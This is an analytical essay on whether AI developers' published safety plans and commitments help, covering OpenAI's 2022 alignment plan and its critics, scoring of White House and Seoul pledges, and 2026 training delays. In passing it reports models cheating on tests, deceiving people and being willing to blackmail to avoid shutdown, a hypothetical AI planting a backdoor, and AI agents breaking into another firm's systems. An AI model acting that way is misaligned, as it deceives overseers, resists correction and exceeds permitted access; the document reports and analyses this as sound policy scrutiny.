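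Amodei's pledge probably raised the standard by which people judged OpenAI's assessor scheme, and had less influence on whether OpenAI created one. Altman matched the pledge within hours, and it is hard to see why he would have used the phrase "employee level" otherwise. But OpenAI had other reasons to admit outsiders. It had already let METR and another researcher investigate the Hugging Face attack on site for six days, it signed the Accord in late September, and California sued it over its safety record the same week it announced the assessors. The pledge's effect on Anthropic is easier to see. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. By then Anthropic had made its promise publicly, so a breakdown in the talks would have been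 embarrassing.

The only penalty for breaking either pledge is embarrassment, and Amodei has asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The pledges also do little yet to help a rival judge whether it can safely slow down. METR now works inside both companies, so it is the obvious body to tell each one how careful the other is being. But it has broad access at Anthropic, while its first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, so its reports cannot yet be used to compare the two fairly.

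## Why publish a safety plan that is known to be incomplete?

The best-known argument for publishing an incomplete safety plan came from two people who praised a plan they disagreed with. A developer that publishes a plan risks embarrassment if it later abandons it, and the risk seems greater when its own researchers already know the plan has holes.

OpenAI had published that plan in August 2022 as *Our approach to alignment research*. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The plan had three parts. First, OpenAI would train its models on human feedback, so that they learned to produce what people rated highly. Second, because people cannot reliably rate work that is too hard for them to follow, OpenAI would train models to help them evaluate it, for example by pointing out flaws in a model's output. Third,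 it would train AI systems to do alignment research, and human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing that research instead of producing it.

OpenAI listed weaknesses of the plan in the same post. Using an AI assistant to evaluate other systems might amplify the assistant's subtle faults. The least capable model that could help much with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it was not properly aligned. OpenAI also admitted that the plan put too little emphasis on robustness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and that the company was underinvesting in both.

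### The challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind

In late 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, praised OpenAI for publishing its safety plan. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* that they disagreed with the approach but thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had told people what it was. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. MIRI had not checked this with the companies, and Soares guessed that individuals at each had plans, or pieces of plans, that the organisation had not agreed on.

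Writing down a plan puts a company's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict. When new evidence undermines an assumption, they can also see which parts of the plan depended on it. A private plan would have both benefits, but publishing it adds outside readers and lets companies compete to have the most sensible plan. Bensinger's request allowed a plan to branch where the company expected to learn something important, and to be vague about sensitive parts.

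When readers asked what MIRI's own plan was, a staff member replied that it had no organisational plan for solving alignment at the time, and was making sure that any idea with even a little hope of working got funding. This is slightly awkward, but the challenge still stands because MIRI was not building AGI. A company that creates a danger has a duty, which its critics do not share, to tell the public how it will handle that danger.

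### What outsiders found in OpenAI's plan

The MIRI post also invited readers to write down their own criticisms of the plan before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs. One commenter could not tell whether OpenAI's leaders had endorsed the plan or only its alignment team had. This matters because an alignment team usually cannot stop the rest of the company from training a more powerful model. The commenter also noticed that OpenAI had called interpretability important without giving it a role in the plan, and compared this to a mathematical proof that never uses one of the theorem's assumptions. The commenter wrote that OpenAI should state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a way to change course if that happened.

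A longer critique, *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (December 2022), listed six things that had to go right and judged how well OpenAI had covered each.

| What has to happen | How well OpenAI had covered it, in the critic's view |
|---|---|
| OpenAI builds models that can help with alignment research | Adequately |
| It uses them mainly for alignment, and slows its work on capabilities when necessary | Inadequately |
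| It can evaluate the alignment strategies that the models propose | Unclear |
| It can tell when it is safe to build a more powerful assistant, and stops anyone from doing so earlier | Not at all |
| It uses a powerful, aligned system to end the period of acute danger | Not at all |
| It has a plan for using such systems to help humanity flourish, and for working out what that means | Not at all |

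The critic worried mainly that a model good enough to do alignment research could also do research that makes AI more capable. By the critic's count, OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. An assistant that tripled everyone's productivity would leave that ratio unchanged and bring dangerous systems closer. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raised the same problem, arguing that product incentives would probably push companies to use their research tools to speed up everything, and that OpenAI should explicitly state any plan it had to prevent this.

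Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's post with two others, had answered several early objections on 5 December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that evaluating research is easier than producing it, so people could supervise AI systems that did research much faster than they could. One of his examples was an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper might take over 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept one. Leike called such agreement incredibly high, but it is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). His other figure, 94% agreement on the papers that earned the top ratings, is stronger evidence. Readers can debate this evidence only because Leike published his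 reasons as well as his conclusion.

Leike also conceded that a flaw is much harder to find when someone has hidden it. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a new model just by manipulating the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it.

Leike responded to the worry about capabilities by saying that companies would automate AI research anyway. He argued that once AI did most of the work, a company could shift computing power to alignment whenever its techniques fell short. He thought it was much easier to ask for computing power than to ask colleagues to stop doing something they were excited about. The December critic agreed that this was easier, but said someone would still have to ask those colleagues to stop.

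Although this exchange did not settle whether the plan would work, it showed that OpenAI had not said how it would decide whether to build the next model. The safety frameworks that developers began publishing in 2023 are attempts to fill that gap, although there is no evidence that these critics prompted them.

OpenAI's goals also became more specific. In July 2023, Leike said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were leading a new team that aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. OpenAI was committing 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. A date and a percentage are much easier to check than three lines of research. But Leike described the 20% as going to the team "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence", and a company could count a lot of its work as part of that effort.

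A published plan also lets readers see how its author's beliefs have held up. In 2022, Leike wrote that he had yet to see a convincing demonstration of language models developing misaligned goals of their own. *Alignment is not solved*, which he published in January 2026 when he was at Anthropic, reports that several models heavily trained with reinforcement learning had cheated on tests or deceived people, and that most had been willing to blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. This had worried him enough in 2025 to write an internal memo. Later models did much better in Anthropic's automated audits, and Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been. But his team had made little progress on hard tasks whose results are difficult to judge, which is where the critics of 2022 had expected trouble.

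Leike wrote this before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so his optimism may have faded since. He also didn't mention the memo publicly until he believed it "didn't age well". Outsiders would have learned more from it in early 2025, when nobody yet knew whether the problem could be solved.

### Did the other developers answer?

Both of the companies that MIRI had challenged published something about three months later. On 7 March, a member of DeepMind's alignment team shared slides titled *DeepMind alignment team's strategy* (2023), and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) followed the next day. The timing suggests that MIRI's challenge may have prompted them, though neither company seems to have credited MIRI. Anthropic wrote that its motto had been "show, don't tell", and that it was now explaining its strategy because more people had become aware of AI progress.

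The DeepMind slides showed some of the competition between plans that Bensinger had hoped for. The team compared its approach with OpenAI's and found that both relied on human feedback and on helping people supervise AI. It was less confident than OpenAI that these methods would work by default, so it put more weight on interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also planned to rely less on AI systems doing alignment research. Readers who doubted OpenAI's plan could now see which of their doubts DeepMind's researchers shared.

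MIRI had asked for a plan that each organisation would announce as its own, but DeepMind had not officially endorsed the slides. The team described them as a work in progress, offered "in the interest of partial communication rather than no communication". Some readers still assumed the slides covered everything the team had thought about. The team later added a note saying the title had been a poor choice.

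Anthropic's document drew a different complaint from Andy Matuschak, who publishes his working notes online. He found it unpersuasive because it did not discuss anyone's incentives. He argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster, and that a claim that they would resist needed an extended justification. He also asked why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. These were useful questions to have on record in March 2023, six months before the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy.

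### Plans, commitments and aspirations

Publishing a plan is riskier if readers will treat every line of it as a promise. On his website, AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman argued that developers should sometimes explain their plans for various situations, but should distinguish these plans from binding commitments. He also argued that a developer that identifies a good action should generally announce that it is taking the action and, where relevant, demonstrate that it has done so. The announcement draws attention to the action, makes the developer more likely to carry it out, earns the developer some credit and may lead others to follow.

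Stein-Perlman still wanted commitments where they made sense. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can often agree on what a company should do if a particular warning sign appears, so a developer can make its promise conditional on that sign. A developer whose promise depends on what its rivals do should also explain what assurance it would need from them.

The distinction between plans and commitments helps answer an objection from Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that companies should not bind themselves to particular safety measures, because researchers keep changing their minds about what works. Two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of training models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with the research. Experts now tend to favour filtering such writing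 out, because it may teach a model to act like a malicious AI or show a misaligned model how to evade its developers' precautions. A company that had promised to add the data would have had to break its promise or do something it now thought was harmful.

Shah is right that promising to use a particular technique would have been a mistake, but publishing a plan to use it would have been fine. The company could have changed its mind and explained why, and other developers might have learned from the explanation. The company could also have kept a promise about procedure, such as publishing how it selects training data about AI safety. Shah would prefer the safety community to focus on expert oversight of the companies, which would be easier if each company had written down what it meant to do.

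Companies also publish ideals that they do not yet live up to. *CSR as aspirational talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, argues that doing so can help bring about the conduct described, although people usually call the gap between a company's words and its conduct hypocrisy. Once an ideal is stated, people inside and outside the company can reason from it and appeal to it when they make decisions. The argument is theoretical and does not show how often companies come to live up to their statements. It also seems to depend on someone using the ideal to oppose a convenient decision. If managers treat publishing the statement as enough, the gap will remain.

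### Can an incomplete plan do harm?

An incomplete plan may persuade people that someone has the problem under control. Critics made this objection to responsible scaling policies in 2023. They disputed what the name suggests, that a company can keep building more powerful models responsibly. The policies set capability thresholds but did not specify what risk of catastrophe the company would accept, so a reader could not tell whether a company that fully followed its policy would be safe.

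That reader would have learned no more if the company had published nothing, and critics could point out the missing risk levels only because they had a policy to read. They largely wanted a more explicit document stating how much risk remained and how the company had estimated it. However, this reply works better for expert readers than for busy ones. OpenAI put its limitations at the end of a technical post, and DeepMind's team found that even a disclaimer near the top did not prevent misunderstanding. A developer that wants to avoid false reassurance should put the unsolved problems in the summary and perhaps in the title. The objection becomes much stronger if the developer then cites the plan as a reason not to regulate.

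A company may also publish a good statement instead of changing what it does. After OpenAI released *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in early 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander responded in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) by asking readers to imagine an excellent statement on climate change from ExxonMobil. In this imagined statement, the company has talked to all the leading environmentalists and firmly commits to doing what they recommend once climate change starts to be a real threat, but will apparently keep selling oil until then.

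Alexander considered the obvious defence that global warming does harm gradually, while AI may be harmless until it reaches some dangerous level. He answered that each advance still uses up time that alignment researchers need. OpenAI had written that it released models gradually so that society could adapt to them. Alexander argued that a company that believed this would release one model, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

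This is a damaging criticism, but Alexander could make it only because OpenAI had explained why it was releasing models. He concluded that people should thank OpenAI for the statement, try to hold it to its word and keep preparing for the possibility that it would betray them. He also wanted firmer commitments. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asked who would decide that the chance was better than even, what counted as AGI and which projects were value-aligned. He compared a good answer to ExxonMobil legally binding itself to change course at exactly 1.5 degrees of warming. Without a trigger that precise, a company can sincerely believe for many years that the time to change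 course has not yet come.

A detailed plan might also help others build more capable AI, and Bensinger accepted this as a reason to be vague about some steps. He also worried that a short public account of a good but strange idea could put people off it permanently. Shah's interview suggests a further concern, that a misaligned model could learn about its developers' precautions from public text. Shah raised this as a reason to filter training data, not as an argument for keeping safety plans secret. But filtering protects only the models of developers who do it, and it does not stop a model from looking up the precautions later.

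These are good reasons to hide how a safeguard works, but much weaker reasons to hide who can stop a release, what evidence would make them do so, or which problems the company has not solved. A bank can tell its customers that two people must approve every large transfer without telling them the codes. A developer can also show the full plan to outside evaluators and let them report whether the unpublished parts support the public summary.

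### Turning a vague sentence into a checkable one

Publishing a safety plan has no benefits if the plan is too vague for anything to contradict it. Outsiders cannot find errors in it or tell when the company departs from it, yet it may still reassure them. The only good reply to this objection is to write more precisely.

In its current framework, Google DeepMind writes only that it will "aim to" tell the authorities about a model that poses an unmitigated, material risk. Suppose that it has such a model and tells nobody. It could answer that it had aimed to, or that the risk was not material. A checkable version might read:

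> If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level before the safeguards for that level are in place, our chief executive will notify the British and American government institutes that test AI models within 72 hours, and will send them the test results and a list of the missing safeguards. If a model crosses an alert threshold and we have not ruled out the critical level within 30 days, we will treat the model as having reached it. Each January we will publish how many notifications we sent in the previous year and how long the slowest one took.

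The middle sentence is there to stop a company from avoiding the duty by never finishing its assessment. It uses Google DeepMind's existing alert thresholds.

Publishing the plan would give Google some credibility, since a company that intended to keep quiet would be uncomfortable publishing it. Officials would know what to expect and could arrange for someone to read the notice. The chief executive's office would have to decide in advance who drafts the notice and who counts the missing safeguards, and it is better to discover a disagreement about that before the 72 hours begin. Outsiders would also learn something from a count of zero in January, whereas they learn nothing from the company's silence today.

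Google would also take on risks. Three days may be too short to tell a dangerous model from a faulty test, so it might send false alarms. A notice sent a day late would clearly breach the commitment, while under the present wording complete silence might not. The annual count could reveal to rivals that Google had a model at a critical level, and the test results could leak from a government office. Staff might become reluctant to run a test that could trigger the deadline, so Google would need to set the testing schedule in advance. Its lawyers would probably point out that a definite statement is easier to sue over, and critics could fault Google for breaking it while leaving vaguer rivals alone.

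Google could reduce these risks by publishing the text as a one-year plan with a review date, then making it a commitment. If 72 hours proved too short, it could change the figure to five days and publish the reason. It could send the annual count to the two institutes immediately and publish it six months later, when rivals would learn less from it.

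## Have developers kept the promises they published?

Few published promises are as easy to check as a 72-hour deadline, so "kept" and "broken" are not enough to describe what developers have done with them. Fair judgements need six verdicts:

- A developer has kept a promise if it did what the text says by the date the text gives.
- It was late if it did so after that date.
- It has reinterpreted the promise if it did something else and claims that this is what the words meant.
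- It has amended the promise before it applied if it changed the text before the old wording would have required it to act.
- It has broken the promise if the old wording still stood, the time came and it did not act.
- A promise is impossible to check if only the company knows the facts, or if the wording is so loose that no fact could contradict it.

Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4, which Obsolete investigated, should be classed as amended. The company changed the text before it released a model to which the old wording would have applied, so it never violated a commitment that was in force. But people who had relied on the original promise got no more from it than if Anthropic had broken it, so an amended promise should not count as kept.

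### What sixteen companies could show

The most systematic assessments cover the White House commitments of 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that signed that year and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They took 30 excerpts from the eight commitments, such as one on reporting safety evaluations. They gave a company a point for each excerpt if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the excerpt describes. They did not count leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

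Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6% of them. The paper calls this substantial agreement, although scoring by coin toss would have produced agreement on about half. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies promised to protect children without saying how much protection would be enough.

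The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points and Apple came last with four. These are the results for the seven companies that signed first:

| Company | All commitments | Red-teaming (attacks by testers) | Security of model weights | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
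| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
| Inflection | 37% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Average of all sixteen | 53% | 35% | 17% or 23% | 64% |

The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the detailed results. Whichever score is used for Palantir, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

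For most of the rubric, a zero means that outsiders cannot check whether a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing publicly about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed, and some secrecy about security is sensible.

Public reporting is a better test, because a company that promised to publish something and did not has broken its promise. The seven original signatories averaged 75% on it. The text asked companies to report both their models' capabilities and their safety evaluations. All sixteen described capabilities, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations to the researchers' satisfaction. As Wang and colleagues note, the market already rewards companies for describing capabilities.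 It offered less reward for reporting safety evaluations.

Some of the missing reports may not be breaches. The July pledge covered only models beyond the industry frontier, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, which may not have been covered by the pledge.

Other scores are too generous. The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies without models that generate either received its four points automatically, as many as Apple earned in total. Companies also received credit for a constructive step even when they did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of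 child sexual exploitation.

The companies' own accounts were even more generous. Meta said it had kept its promise to share safety information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models. Salesforce cited a programme that paid outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say that it covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues gave no points for either claim. Both companies reinterpreted their promises, though Meta's reading is more defensible because rivals can read what it publishes. However, the promise covered warnings that a company would want to give its rivals privately.

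These results largely agree with an earlier, simpler check by Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review*. In 2024 she asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, and less evidence that companies shared information or let outsiders report problems.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish regular reports on how they are meeting each commitment, and praise a page on Anthropic's website that did this. Such a page helps only while it stays complete. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* cites the watchdog group The Midas Project, which found in early 2025 that several of the White House promises had disappeared from the site, apparently without notice. Deleting a promise from a website does not withdraw it, but makes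 it easier to forget. In its July 2026 update, Anthropic organised its account by area of work and noted that its commitments overlap considerably. This is tidier, but it makes any particular promise harder to check.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Seoul commitments are easier to judge because they required each company to produce a framework by 10 February 2025, when the French summit opened. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each framework had to set out the company's thresholds and the steps it would take to stay below them.

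AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories. An undated list from about the time of the French summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows what they had published:

| What the company had published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
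| A draft | xAI |
| Something else | IBM (a summary of its existing governance practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nine of the sixteen original signatories had done what they promised, at least in outline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that other organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. Of the four that appear on METR's list, only the start-up Magic had published a framework. 01.AI, MiniMax and Nvidia had not, though Nvidia published one later.

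A published framework may not contain everything the Seoul text required. For example, Google DeepMind's rule that development may continue past a critical level for misuse is hard to reconcile with the promise to stop when risks exceed the thresholds. The company could argue that securing the model weights keeps the risk tolerable, and the Seoul text does not rule this out. A count of published frameworks therefore shows which companies met the deadline, but it is weak evidence of whether they kept the rest of the promise.

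xAI was late. It published its draft on the day the summit opened, wrote that it would apply to future models, and promised a revised version within three months. That date passed in May without a new version, and xAI published its final framework on 20 August 2025. A generous reader could count the draft as a framework and say that xAI met the Seoul deadline. Even so, it missed the deadline it then set for itself by more than three months, and nobody had forced it to choose that date.

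### Promises that depend on one word

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of its computing power over four years on aligning superintelligence, a precise figure that still left room for dispute. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported, based on about half a dozen sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. The sources also said that nobody had made clear whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end.

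If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI broke the promise as most readers would have understood it. The company could still defend itself on the literal wording. The four years end in July 2027, and Leike's description of the promise left room to count work outside the team. The 20% is also a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that power has grown tenfold since then, the promised amount is now 2% of the total, and OpenAI may well have spent that much on alignment. OpenAI probably broke its promise to the team, but outsiders can't check whether it has kept its promise to the public, because they don't know how much computing power it had in July 2023 or what it counts as alignment work.

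Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It published the model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had already defended its reporting in April, saying that it considered the model an experimental release and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The model did not become generally available until June, so the card came out earlier than Google had said it would.

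Neither the White House promise on public reporting nor the Seoul text specified a number of days, so Google missed no written deadline. Its explanation is still poor, because a safety report is supposed to inform people about a model they can use, and the public could use this one from March. The fairest verdict is that Google reinterpreted its promise and was late by any ordinary understanding of it.

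The pledges to give evaluators employee-like access may be judged similarly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments have only partly held up in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. "Employee-like" is vague enough that each company can claim to have kept its word, even though the access they give differs considerably.

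### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised that it beat rival models on standard tests. Some people in the AI safety community considered this a betrayal. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, had believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen had formed a similar impression when he talked with Amodei in October 2022, which was that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only its second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to advance the frontier.

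Anthropic's early conduct fitted this description. The first two versions of Claude were weaker than OpenAI's best models. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had delayed the first version by about six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to start a race.

There is little written evidence that Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier. In its 2023 statement of views, the company wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. That passage is about publishing research and includes no promise about which models the company would release. Some employees later said that staying behind the frontier had been a strategic priority at the time but never a commitment.

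People who feel misled reply that several listeners misunderstood the company in the same way over several years, and that the misunderstanding always helped the company. Investors and staff acted on what they believed. A company in that position should correct the mistake when it learns of it, or explain what has changed. But supporters badly wanted one developer to behave as they hoped, and may have mistaken a description of its current strategy for a promise. Both explanations could be partly true.

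Anthropic did not publish a commitment that it could have broken. Outsiders cannot check whether Amodei gave a firmer assurance in private. He has since been more open about the trade-off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that being in the lead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also accelerates the field, which is far from a policy of waiting for others to go first.

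### Two slowdowns in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on a new model in 2026. Both described this as caution, but neither was simply following requirements it had already published.

Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

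OpenAI's framework requires a halt when a model is at the Critical level, but in early August OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was at that level. If the requirement applies only once OpenAI has reached that conclusion, its restrictions went beyond what it had promised. If serious doubt is enough to trigger the requirement, the restrictions fell short, because OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI would have done well to settle this in advance, since a company is likely to have doubts about a model before it is certain.

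From 1 September there was no such doubt, and OpenAI could continue only if it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It evidently believed it had. A reader who trusts OpenAI's judgement would say it kept the promise, but outsiders cannot check this because the company sets and applies the standard itself.

OpenAI's leaders freely chose which work to pause, how long to pause it and when to resume. They also had reasons to slow down apart from the framework. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) connects OpenAI's training pause to the attack on Hugging Face. A company whose agents had just broken into another firm's systems would probably have paused some work anyway. The framework seems to have had more influence on what OpenAI told the public. If OpenAI had never published a Critical level, it could have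 restricted work on Astra without revealing how dangerous the model might be.

Anthropic had less of a written obligation, because it had given up its promise to pause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this left "no commitments, only statements of intent". In September, Amodei called for slower progress across the industry without promising that Anthropic would slow down alone. On 30 November, he announced that the company had delayed its next model's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January.

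The delay will last at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei's promise to extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January.

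Anthropic had also slowed down earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had paused training in some environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed systems in which it tests models, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. The training pauses did follow incidents. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026).

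A sceptic could ask whether the November delay hurt Anthropic much, or whether it happened at all. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders had not seen the original date and will not see training begin. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That rise is weak evidence about how much the delay hurt Anthropic, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

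The best evidence that the delay was real is Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which had disclosed five weeks earlier that the company put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to improve its security. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing, believes that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing also warned that such delays could reduce revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

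Six weeks is a substantial delay if Amodei is right that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. The delay may set Anthropic back less than this, however, because staff can keep preparing for the run while they wait. The company has also held back the general release of some new advanced models, according to Scripps News, and Amodei called the resulting delays costly.

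Anthropic chose all of this freely, so the delay is evidence that the company will sometimes slow down without having promised to, not that it keeps its promises. That was not obvious in October, when Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace the frontier alone. He may still be right, because postponing one training run to improve security is a much smaller step than pacing the frontier.

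The announcement also contained new statements that outsiders can judge later. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, the wait will be very difficult to check unless evaluators inside the company can see how staff are using the new model.

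### What would they have done without the promise?

Even if every company had kept every promise, this would not show that the promises had changed anything, because the companies might have promised only what they already intended to do. A developer could also have a perfect record because it promised very little.

Wang and colleagues' scores cannot show whether the pledges changed companies' behavior, because they cover only companies that signed and include no similar companies that didn't. The researchers also searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, some of which may predate the first pledge in July. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the early signers already behaved more as the commitments asked. Similarly, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI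 safety, averaged 74% while the other companies averaged 41%, but careful companies may be more likely to join. Membership also earned most of them a point, because the rubric gave credit for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks.

The Seoul frameworks are better evidence that a promise can change what companies do. Three of the original signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and seven more published their first one afterwards. Six of those seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, whose framework was a draft) did so between 3 and 10 February 2025, the last eight days before the French summit. They are very unlikely to have all chosen that week without a shared deadline. The promise clearly affected when they published, and in some cases it probably affected whether they did. The timing does not show that any of them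 then handled a model more carefully.

Anthropic's delays, however, seem to have depended more on its leaders' views of the danger than on any written commitment. The company held back the first Claude before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy, and it postponed its next training run after giving up its promise to pause. It might have behaved differently under different leaders or with a rival further ahead.

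The disputed cases are also a poor sample for judging how often developers keep their promises. Journalists and watchdogs investigate broken promises but do not write about a company that publishes its model cards on time. Some breaches never become public either, so the cases undercount both kept and broken promises, and the two errors may not cancel out.

Internal documents would show more about what a promise changed. For example, a company might schedule a release for May, promise in March to finish certain tests first, and then move the release to July. If nothing else explained the delay, the dated schedules would show that the promise had caused it. METR's staff at Anthropic could look for such records, starting with the original plan for pre-training in November.

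## Why did Anthropic give up its promise to pause?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind its models. By Anthropic's own account, none of its models had triggered that commitment by then. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published an unusually detailed explanation of how he thought the old promise had helped and harmed the company. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral witness. But much of what he describes happened inside the company, and few others who saw it have written about it.

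### What the old policy promised

The first version, published in September 2023, grouped models and the safeguards they needed into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later, when it expected to know more about the dangers. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, the company wrote that this scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety rules for them.

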